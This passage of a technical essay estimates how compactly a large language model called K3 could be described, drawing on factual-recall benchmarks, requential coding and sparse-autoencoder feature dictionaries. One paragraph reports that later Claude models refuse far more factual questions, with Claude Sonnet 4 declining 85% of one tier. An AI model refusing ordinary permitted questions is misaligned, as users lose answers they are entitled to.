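|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

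Even these wide bands are probably too narrow at the top, since very few of the calibration models have a trillion parameters or more. K3, which came out after Li's latest calibration model, would be a good test. On Li's line, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters should score about 79%.

Later Opus models decline to answer far more often, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer, so the low figure for Opus 4.8 almost certainly doesn't mean that Anthropic shrank the model. Li's clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4. It refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and scored 21.5 points lower overall.

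The estimates also depend heavily on how one scores the answers. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted points for wrong answers but, contrary to the paper's description, counted a negative score in any tier as zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and made the line relating score to size too flat, so high scores produced size estimates that were too large. Sturb and LawrenceC removed this floor along with 131 doubtful questions, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They aren't confident in that estimate either.

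Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version does not deduct points for wrong answers, and it reports bands. It ranks open models by size reasonably well, but the method has produced estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters for the same model, so it can't be used to determine how large that model is.

It also can't count the facts in a model. Scores rise with the logarithm of size because each tier contains rarer facts than the last, and 200 questions per tier don't show how many facts that rare exist. The useful finding for K3 is that larger models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts, so at least some of the additional space holds such facts.

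### Facts, procedures and the Densing Law

Li divides a model's parameters into three parts, N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling. N_fact stores specific facts, such as names and dates, N_proc covers procedures, including reasoning, following instructions and using tools, and N_ling covers language, from grammar to vocabulary. Li argues that better training can fit procedures and language into fewer parameters, but that a fact such as the year a contest began has to be stored because it can't be worked out from anything else. If the procedures turned out to be a short program, as some researchers hope, facts could make up nearly all of the equivalent program's length.

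The "Densing Law" offers a way to test this. It is a trend that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2024, in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months. If it held for facts, newer models should know more than older ones of the same size. Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to the formula

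score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

where N is the number of parameters and β₁ came out at 0.149. Under the Densing Law, 3.5 months of progress is worth as much as doubling N, which adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.045, to the score. That makes β₂ about +0.0129 a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured value was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so there was no clear improvement at all.

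Results on other benchmarks were very different. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, and scores on the broader MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, rose by only 0.03, though that figure is based on just ten models. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the date test on the first version of the data with controls for developer and model family, with and without the scoring floor, and the trend stayed close to zero each time. This is the most solid result of their work. They also point out that the Densing Law was never intended to cover factual recall, so the result limits where the law applies but doesn't refute it.

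The three-way split is only a way of thinking about the problem. Li doesn't measure the size of any part, and the same weights may well serve more than one. The different trends fit the idea that procedures compress and facts don't. They also fit a simpler explanation, that developers have spent the past few years training for science questions and code and have had little reason to train for facts like the founding dates of obscure museums.

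### Does a fixed rate mean that facts can't be shortened?

Current training methods store a constant number of facts per parameter, but a shorter encoding may exist. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorize the labels of N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors and provided that the tokens are sufficiently distinct. A trillion labels would then need about a million parameters, whereas at 2 bits per parameter even yes-or-no labels would need 500 billion.

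However, this reduces the number of parameters, not the length of the program. Kajitsuka and Sato count the bits in each parameter separately, and a trillion random yes-or-no labels contain a trillion bits, so a network with a million parameters would need a million bits in each to store them. The figure of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter therefore describes networks trained by gradient descent, while no program of any kind can store random content in fewer bits than it contains.

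The case for incompressibility is weaker for real facts, though, because they are not random. Li concedes that a founding year takes only about 9 bits if it is known to fall within the past five centuries. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a person's working city took no bits, because it followed from the employer. A clever enough program might derive many more facts from one another, such as a town's climate from its location, or much of a family's history from a few dates. Li's questions deliberately avoid facts of this kind, so they can't show how common such facts are in everything a model knows.

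### How many facts would fit

Suppose a fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million possible answers. At 2 bits per parameter, K3 could hold 0.70 terabytes, or 5.6 trillion bits, which is room for 280 billion facts.

Wikidata, the public database of facts run by Wikipedia's parent foundation, had 1.65 billion statements in early 2025, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia mirror. K3 would have room for 170 times as many. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) gives a broader count of 8.08 billion entries, which lowers the ratio to 35. Much of Wikidata is also not general knowledge, since about a third of its items have always been records of scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper.

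Part of the gap must be knowledge that Wikidata leaves out, such as the plots of novels, the arguments of a Python function, or what people usually say when they return a faulty kettle. A model trained on much of the web will have learned a great deal of this, but no one has a good count of how much.

A fact may also take far more than 20 bits to store in practice. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes over the data, to memorize all the facts in Wikidata. At that rate, K3 would have room for fewer than three Wikidatas. At 20 bits per fact and 2 bits per parameter, Wikidata's 1.65 billion statements would fit into 16.5 billion parameters, 60 times fewer than Lu and colleagues estimate. Counting more entries and allowing for fewer repetitions would close some of this difference, but the 280 billion figure clearly assumes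 close to ideal storage.

K3 may also hold far fewer facts than it has room for, as results from Li's questions suggest. Half of the hardest tier comes from Wikidata, and the best models get only 22 to 28% of that tier right, including some lucky guesses. K3 has space for 170 times the contents of Wikidata but can't answer many questions drawn from it, so it is evidently not using most of that space for facts of this sort. The rest could hold other kinds of knowledge, procedures, or very little.

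The number of facts affects the size of a readable program even more than that of a short one, because a 40-byte line of code takes 320 bits, 16 times what the fact itself needs. At one fact per line, 280 billion facts would take 11 terabytes, seven times the size of K3's weights file. If K3 held only about as many facts as Wikidata, they would take 66 gigabytes, somewhat less than Google's repository in 2015.

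## Requential coding: describing the training instead of the weights

A training script, its data and a random seed together form a program that outputs a model's weights. Running it again with the same arithmetic produces the same weights, so the combined length of the three is another upper limit on the length of an equivalent program. This limit hardly depends on the number of parameters, because doubling a network's width changes only one number in the script.

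If training needs no data, the limit on program size can be tiny. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information. A short script could regenerate all of it, given thousands of hours on specialized chips.

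Training a language model requires data. K3's training set, assumed earlier to be ten trillion tokens, would take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes a token, or 26 times the size of the weights file. The training script is a useful description of K3 only if something much shorter can replace the data.

### Compressing the data with the model that learns from it

Prequential coding, which the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed in 1984, compresses a dataset with the same model that trains on it. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch, which gives them the same slightly better network to use for the next one. By the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained network, without the sender transmitting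 any weights. The total length of the code is the sum of the losses on each new batch, or the area under the loss curve.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tried this on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The receiver already had the images and needed only the labels, which take 199,000 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. Sending a trained network first, at 32 bits per weight, would take more than 8.6 million bits, far more than sending the labels directly. Prequential coding with an eight-layer network reduced the total to 4,100 bits, about 500 bytes, which specify both the labels and the trained network. That network recognized 99.5% of new digits.

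On CIFAR10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, the labels shrank only from 166,000 bits to 45,300. A large network predicts badly at first, and the bits wasted early on stay in the total. After about 1,000 photographs, each new label took fewer bits than with plain encoding, but the total didn't drop below plain encoding's until 5,000.

The 500 bytes leave out the images, which the receiver had from the start. A language model has no such separate input, because it predicts the text itself, so the code must include all of the text. Even if K3 had predicted its training text at two bits per token throughout training, ten trillion tokens would take 2.5 terabytes. The true figure would be higher, since early predictions are worse. The prequential code is a longer description of K3 than the weights file.

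Most of that length says nothing about the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, split the expected length into two sums:

E[L] = Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ E[KL(P* ‖ Pₜ)]

Xₜ is the batch at step t, P* is the true source of the data and Pₜ is the model at that step. The sum of the H terms is the entropy of the data, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need. It grows at the same rate regardless of how much the model learns. If a network made a single pass over random tokens with 11 bits of entropy each, like those in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments, the code would grow by 11 bits per token even though the network learned nothing that helped it predict the next one.

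### Separating what can be learned from noise

Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity to capture only the learnable part of a dataset. For every program P that can compute the probability of a dataset X within a time limit T, add the bits for the program to the expected bits for the data:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Epiplexity is the length |P| of the program with the smallest total, and time-bounded entropy is the other term for that program. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, because no program can do better than guessing. A string that repeats 01 has very little of either.

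Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 binary cells would look after 48 updates under a fixed rule. With rule 15, the models soon found the pattern, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the loss never improved, so entropy was high and there was no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

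Yet a few lines of ordinary code would apply any of the three rules perfectly and almost instantly. The definition of epiplexity covers all programs, but Finzi and colleagues estimate it only from neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. A network can therefore use many bits for something a much shorter program could compute. The same may be true of parts of a language model, so even an exact count of the bits K3 learned could be far larger than the length of the shortest equivalent program.

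The easiest way to estimate epiplexity is to take the prequential code length and subtract the bits needed to encode the same data with the finished model. The difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which Blier and Ollivier had already interpreted as the information in the parameters. Anyone with a training log can compute it, but it isn't a valid upper limit, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. For example, if the shortest description of the data and model together takes 100 bits, and the data takes 80 once the model is known, the model accounts for 20. If practical codes need 110 and 95 bits instead, the difference is 15, which is too low. The subtraction also doesn't produce a file from which anyone could rebuild the model.

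### Sending an index instead of the data

Requential coding produces an actual code for the model, and it does so by not reproducing any particular dataset. For the purpose of training, one random batch of English text is about as good as another. The sender can therefore choose a batch that is cheap to describe:

1. Both sides start with the same untrained model, called the student, and the same random seed. The sender also has a teacher, a model that is slightly ahead of the student.
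2. The seed determines a long numbered series of candidate batches, all drawn from the student's own predictions. Both sides can generate the same series.
3. The sender compares the probabilities that the two models give to each candidate, and picks one using a rule that makes the result a random sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the number of the chosen batch.
5. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train the student on it. They then repeat the process from step 2 with the next version of the teacher.

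The equivalent program consists of the training script, the seed and the list of batch numbers, so the receiver needs neither the teacher nor any real text.

This way of picking the candidate is called relative entropy coding. Suppose a token is either A or B, and the student gives A a probability of 75% and B 25%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The sender goes through the student's draws, accepting every B but only one A in three. Each draw then has a 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25 chance of being an accepted A, the same as for an accepted B, so the accepted token follows the teacher's distribution. This is wasteful for a single token, because writing down the number of the accepted draw takes about two bits on average, while naming the token takes one.

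The method saves space on long batches. In a batch of 1,000 such tokens, the teacher typically produces about 500 B's and the student about 250. The student will produce a batch with 500 B's roughly once in 2²⁰⁷ attempts, so a number about 207 bits long can identify one. This matches the KL divergence, which is 0.2075 bits per token for these probabilities. Encoding the same batch directly with the student's probabilities, as in prequential coding, would take about 1,208 bits. If the student's probabilities were the same as the teacher's, the sender could always take the first candidate, using only a few bits per batch.

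For the whole training run, Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length is at most

Σ [KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ)) + 5.21]

where Qₜ is the teacher and Pₜ the student at step t. The last two terms are the overhead of writing down a number without knowing in advance how large it will be. For the batch of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 207.5 + 15.4 + 5.2, or 228 bits.

Finding the right candidate is hard because the number to search grows as 2 to the power of the divergence. The example's 1,000-token batch would require searching about 10⁶² candidates, and real batches, which contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, would require far more. Splitting the example batch into 50 blocks of 20 tokens would reduce the search to about 18 candidates per block, but the overhead for each block would raise the total from 228 bits to about 700.

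Qiu and colleagues therefore never created the compressed files. They trained the student on batches drawn directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They report the lengths of codes that provably exist but that nobody could feasibly produce. These lengths still give an upper limit on program length, since a program doesn't have to be easy to find. They also show that an actual code would very probably be close to the calculated length. For a 100-million-parameter model, a conservative estimate put the difference below 1%.

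Their teacher has the same design and starting weights as the student but trains on real text. To keep the two close, they average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student doesn't have to match random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to an exact copy of the student, then train it on real text until it regains its previous loss. The student isn't trained during this recovery, so the recovery adds nothing to the code.

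### What Qiu and colleagues measured

The main comparison used models with about 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens. One set learned web text letter by letter, another learned it in the usual word pieces, and a third learned greyscale images pixel by pixel. At each step, the requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. In total, it was shorter than a 4-bit copy of the weights (50 megabytes) on all three datasets, though by a smaller margin for text in word pieces. The prequential code was longer than the original 32-bit weights.

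The 4-bit copy was hypothetical, and Qiu and colleagues assumed in its favor that rounding would do it no harm. A 4-bit file is still a fairly weak baseline, because people have compressed K3 much further. Results near or below one bit per parameter are more impressive, because ordinary rounding has to keep at least one bit for each parameter, and K3 stopped working at 1.125 bits.

As the models grew, the code needed to reach the same loss got shorter, even though the weights file grew about a hundredfold. For each dataset, Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of the smallest model they plotted as the target and measured how many bits the larger models had used when they reached it. The models ranged from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on images and letter-by-letter text, and up to one billion on text split into word pieces. Larger models learn more from each batch, so they need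 fewer batches, and therefore fewer bits, to reach a given loss.

The same happened with ensembles, in which several models average their predictions. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight models with 77 million parameters each, all on the same stream of batches from one teacher. One list of batch numbers is enough to rebuild all eight, because they differ only in their random starting weights. The ensemble of eight has eight times the parameters of a single model but reached that model's final loss with a shorter code.

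Some of this saving requires extra computation, because a larger model or an ensemble takes more work to unpack. Qiu and colleagues think small models might also have shorter codes if a larger model helped to encode their training batches. The file's length is thus a poor measure of what the finished model contains, but these experiments show that the number of parameters needn't determine the length of an equivalent program.

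The length of the code also depends on what the data contains. After one pass over five billion tokens, models trained on random strings or simple repetition had very short codes. Models trained on images had much longer codes, and models trained on text had the longest. Morris and colleagues' networks did store random strings, but they were trained on those strings for thousands of passes.

The most useful experiments for estimating K3's code are those in which models and datasets grow together. Past work on scaling suggests that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and models with this ratio are called compute-optimal. Their requential code takes about one bit per parameter. The rate falls as the models grow, and Qiu and colleagues fit a power law to their five largest models, the largest of which has one billion parameters. They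 plot the line but don't state its exponent. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, had already extrapolated a similar decline, but using the less rigorous method of subtracting the final loss.

One more figure comes from a guarantee about performance on new text. If a model has a short code relative to its training data, it can't have achieved its training loss mainly by memorizing. Qiu and colleagues calculate that its loss on new text will, with 99% probability, exceed its training loss by no more than

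C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is approximately the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters and a vocabulary of 96 characters, the result is 0.26 nats. Since Σ is positive, C can be at most about 0.017, which means the code takes no more than about 0.49 bits per parameter. "About one bit" is therefore a round number, and the true rate depends on the text and how the model splits it up.

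### What the rate would mean for K3

At one bit per parameter, a program for a model of K3's size would take 2.8 trillion ÷ 8 bytes, or 0.35 terabytes. This is about a quarter of the 1.42 terabytes estimated for a losslessly compressed K3, and equivalent to 8.75 billion lines of code. It is 28% of the 1.26 terabytes that a network this large could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter, so if K3 resembled Qiu and colleagues' models, most of its capacity would be unused.

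However, K3 is 2,800 times as large as the largest of those models and differs from them in other ways that matter. The table shows how the extrapolated size changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit for every parameter | 2.8 trillion bits | 350 GB |
| Rate falls as N^−0.1, from 1 bit at a billion parameters | 2.8 trillion × 0.45 bits | 160 GB |
| Rate falls as N^−0.2, from the same point | 2.8 trillion × 0.20 bits | 72 GB |
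| 0.05 bits for every training token, with ten trillion tokens | 0.5 trillion bits | 63 GB |
| 1 bit for every parameter active on a given token | 104 billion bits | 13 GB |

The exponents of 0.1 and 0.2 are only illustrations. A straight line fitted to five small models can't determine the exponent precisely enough, because a small change in it makes a large difference over a factor of 2,800.

The rate per token comes from dividing one bit per parameter by 20 tokens per parameter. K3 would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 20 per parameter. With ten trillion, it would have only 3.6, so less information would have passed from the data into each weight. But it would have 96 tokens per active parameter, far more than the compute-optimal number. Qiu and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, in which every weight is active for every token, so their results don't show which count to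 use for a mixture of experts. Li's finding that factual knowledge depends more on total than on active parameters suggests that 13 gigabytes is too low.

Fine-tuning would add to all of these sizes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies prequential coding to fine-tuning. The sender transmits the desired answers, encoded with the predictions of the model as it learns. For example, ten billion tokens of answers at one bit per token would add 1.25 gigabytes, which is little compared with 350 gigabytes. The receiver in this scheme already has the questions, but a self-contained program would have to include them. Reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts, could add even less, since the receiver could regenerate the attempts from the seed and would need only the scores and the questions.

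The choice of teacher could have a much larger effect. Qiu and colleagues' code exactly reproduces the student, a new model that performs similarly to the teacher, and their procedure keeps the teacher close to the student throughout training. K3 already exists, so a program for it would have to train a student to imitate K3. Saved copies of K3 from throughout its training could serve as a series of teachers, each only slightly ahead of the student. With just the finished K3 as a teacher, the untrained student would start very far behind, and every early batch would take many bits to encode.

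In that case, the code would be about as long as the area between the student's loss curve and K3's loss. In their work on epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues found that estimates based on this area were typically several times the length of requential codes. Tripling 0.35 terabytes gives 1.05 terabytes, and quadrupling it gives 1.4, about the size of the compressed weights file. The saving could therefore disappear, and the student would still be only approximately equivalent to K3.

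That approximation could be quite close, even with a code of this length. If the code has one bit per parameter and the student trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the divergence between teacher and student averages 0.05 bits per token over the run. The 861-gigabyte rounded copy of K3 has a divergence of 0.26. This doesn't show that a student of K3 would do better than the rounded copy, because the two figures come from different texts and very different models, and resetting the teacher to match the student lowers the first figure.

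### Running the program

Before it could predict anything, the program would have to repeat the student's training. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, and prediction two. With 104 billion active parameters and ten trillion tokens, repeating the training of K3's student would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as generating 30 trillion tokens with the finished model. The receiver would also have to reproduce the sender's arithmetic exactly, including rounding errors. If the two copies of the student ever differed, the batch numbers would start pointing to the wrong batches.

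The code probably contains bits that the finished model no longer needs, because each training step makes the code longer, even if the student later forgets what it learned in that step. According to Qiu and colleagues, how to remove this forgotten information is an open problem, and solving it could shorten the code.

Compressing the model this way doesn't make it any easier to understand. The compressed file is a list of enormous numbers, each identifying a batch of text that the student generated partway through its training. Changing one of them would alter the rest of the training in ways no one could predict without running it. Running the original program produces an ordinary file of weights, as unreadable as the one Moonshot released.

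## Feature dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

To understand a model, researchers usually study its activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, rather than its weights. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each broke down the activity of one layer of a commercial model into millions of features, many of which stand for something recognizable. At K3's scale, a dictionary of 34 million features would take up 2 gigabytes if it listed only the features' names, and up to 23 terabytes if it also included the vectors needed to use them.

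### Superposition

Each layer of K3 adds its output to the residual stream, the list of 7,168 numbers that carries each token through the model. A single number in this list, or a single neuron inside a layer, does not necessarily stand for one thing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) inspected 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a typical neuron responded in several unrelated contexts.

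The superposition hypothesis explains why. It holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activity, and fits in far more directions than there are dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Two random directions in 7,168 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√7,168, or 1.2%, so a layer that checks for one feature also picks up about 1.2% of the strength of any other active feature. With 300 others active at equal strength, these errors partly cancel and come to about √300 × 1.2%, or 20% of the signal, which a network can tolerate. With a million active, the errors would be 12 times as large as the signal, so superposition only works if few features are active at once.

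### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate features from the mixture. For activity x, it computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The detecting vector eᵢ measures how much of feature i is present. The offset bᵢ sets a threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second line rebuilds the activity by multiplying each active feature's writing vector dᵢ by the feature's strength, summing the results, and adding a constant c. Every feature therefore needs two vectors, each with as many entries as x.

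Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for each token. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the writing vectors to match. The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

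Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to code that adds numbers. When the researchers held this feature at five times its normal maximum while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies, Sonnet's output described the function as adding and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2.

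This comes close to meeting the test of readability suggested earlier, since a person can tell what the part does and predict what happens if it changes. These examples are among the clearest, though. Randomly chosen features were still more specific than neurons in automated ratings, but Gao and colleagues say that many GPT-4 features don't yet have a single clear meaning when viewed at random points where they are active.

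### Rare concepts

Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To find out which concepts get a feature, they checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often its name appears in text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left 12 million live ones and a threshold of roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

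By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. K3 has probably learned many rarer concepts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored facts well when each appeared 1,000 times in training, which is once per ten billion tokens in a training set of ten trillion. Giving every concept of that rarity its own feature would take about ten billion live features, 800 times as many as in Sonnet's largest dictionary.

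That is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries, and it assumes that a rare concept needs its own feature. A model could instead combine features, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*'s example of representing New York City with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". It is also unclear whether the threshold comes from Sonnet or from the dictionary, because both learned from similar text. If it comes from the dictionary, training on text chosen for rare concepts might reveal those concepts without a much larger dictionary.

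Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of the total number of features, but think it quite likely that they are "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all, even in the one layer they studied. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary preserves

OpenAI's dictionary had 16 million features, of which only 7% were dead, and covered a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. To test it, Gao and colleagues replaced that layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured GPT-4's next-token loss.

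Earlier work compared such a loss with the loss when all the activity at that layer is set to zero. On this scale, the unaltered model scores 100%, the zeroed model scores 0%, and GPT-4's dictionary scores 98.2%. This score makes the dictionary look better than it is, because zeroing the activity raises the loss so much. For example, if the loss is normally 2 bits per token and rises to 12 when the layer is zeroed, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18 bits. The extra 0.18 bits could be the difference between two generations of models.

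Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the damage from approximating a single layer of GPT-4 by how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They found that it would need 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. If both models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller one would have about a third of GPT-4's parameters and a third of its training text. The damage is this large even though all the other layers still run on their original weights.

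Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their largest dictionary until it stopped improving, so the 10% figure isn't a limit on the method. The figure may be too high for long documents, because all their experiments used passages of 64 tokens, and tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct.

The more recent *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the model, with dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the widest, at four layers of each model, have about a million. Wider dictionaries gave better reconstructions without becoming noticeably harder to interpret. *Gemma Scope 2* reports added loss and unexplained variance rather than compute recovered, so its results can't be compared directly with the 10% for GPT-4. Google DeepMind (2025)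 describes the collection as a microscope for debugging and auditing models, which doesn't require the dictionaries to replace the model.

### From a count to a length

Suppose K3 needs 34 million features per layer. This figure is extrapolated from Sonnet, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. It is probably low, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. The table gives three ways to convert the count into a length.

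| What the program contains | Calculation | Size | Lines of 40 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60-byte label for each feature | 34 million × 60 bytes | 2 GB | 51 million |
| Two 4-bit vectors for each feature, at one layer | 34 million × 2 × 7,168 × 4 bits | 244 GB | 6.1 billion |
| The same at all 93 layers | 244 GB × 93 | 23 TB | 570 billion |

The labels would make a 2-gigabyte text, slightly longer than the Linux kernel's source code. They can be this short because the reader already knows what they refer to. "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge" takes 55 bytes, but a program would also need a way to recognize those references in every language the model reads. An ordinary interpreter could use the labels only as documentation. Something like a language model could run them as a program, but the program's size would then leave out the information stored in the interpreter,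 as it would in a programming language with a built-in command for GPT-2.

Gao and colleagues tested how well explanations can replace features, using short patterns of tokens with wildcards instead of English labels. They predicted each feature's strength in GPT-2 from its pattern, rebuilt the activity from those predictions and ran the rest of the model on it. This captured more of GPT-2's behavior than explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, a weak baseline. The quality of the patterns varied widely. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's matches were correct, and the pattern matched 56% of the cases where the feature was active. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

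The vectors do work in an ordinary program, but they take up far more space than the experts they help to explain. K3's experts take up about 16 gigabytes per layer, and a dictionary for one layer would be 15 times as large. All 93 dictionaries together would be about 15 times as large as the K3 download. If two-thirds of the features were dead, as in Sonnet's largest dictionary, deleting them would leave 12 million per layer, and the dictionaries would still take up 8 terabytes in total.

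Superposition accounts for much of this growth. Millions of features share the same weights in the model, but the dictionary writes out each one separately. A feature's two vectors take 57,000 bits, while K3's file contains only about 3,900 bits for each of the 3.2 billion features in this estimate. Most of the dictionaries' bits must be redundant, since they follow from the weights and the procedure that trained the dictionaries. A short script could make K3 generate text from a fixed seed, train the dictionaries on its activity and reproduce all 23 terabytes of the written-out dictionaries, so their shortest description needn't be much longer than K3's own.

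A more compact format would also help. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits each writing vector to nonzero numbers at a few positions, fixed before training, and uses the same vector for detecting. For illustration, if a tenth of the positions were enough for K3, one layer would take about 12 gigabytes instead of 244. The paper's main comparison uses a dictionary of 4,096 features for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and measures lost performance on the lenient scale that starts from zeroed activity.

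### Why the count depends on the dictionary

Anthropic chose the dictionary's size, 34 million features, before training it. A larger dictionary usually divides the same activity more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some of the additional features were new, however, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. A feature count doesn't show how much of the increase comes from splitting and how much from new features.

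Gao and colleagues found no dictionary size at which the reconstruction error vanished, though one would expect such a size if a model had a definite number of features. For GPT-4, they fitted a formula to the error in which one part shrinks as the dictionary grows and the other depends only on the number of active features. With 32 active features per token, the formula gives an error of about 30% of the variance for 16 million features and 23% for ten billion. An error of about 20% would remain however large the dictionary was.

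A large enough dictionary would get below that floor, because one with an entry for every possible state of the layer would reconstruct everything. Gao and colleagues don't fully understand the result, but they suggest that some of the activity has little or no structure for a dictionary to exploit. When they trained autoencoders on random noise, making the dictionary ten times larger cut the error by only about 9%, compared with 45% for activity from GPT-2. The unexplained part could be unimportant noise, or information that the model uses but doesn't store as separate directions, in which case no count of features would be complete.

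Adding up the counts for different layers can also count the same feature more than once. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that appears at layer 30 may still be there at layer 31, and two separately trained dictionaries will both include it. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into ones spanning several layers, they got many features for more or less the same concept, and had to skip those that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. The 23-terabyte estimate for K3 is not corrected for this duplication. If every feature persisted through ten layers and needed writing down only once, the estimate would fall to 2.3 terabytes.

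Features can also recur in different models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, each with its own encoder and decoder. Adding a new model later requires training only its encoder and decoder, and the shared features and their descriptions stay the same. This suggests that people could write many of the labels once and use them for several models, but each model would still need its own stored vectors to connect it to the labels.

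### Choosing a size by description length

Since larger dictionaries keep finding finer distinctions, researchers need a rule for when to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activity, within a set tolerance for error. They call the result an MDL-SAE, for minimal description length. The total is the bits needed to send the feature strengths plus the bits for the decoder that turns them back into activity. For each token, the first part takes at most about

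L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits used for each strength and D the size of the dictionary. The logarithm is the cost of saying which feature is active.

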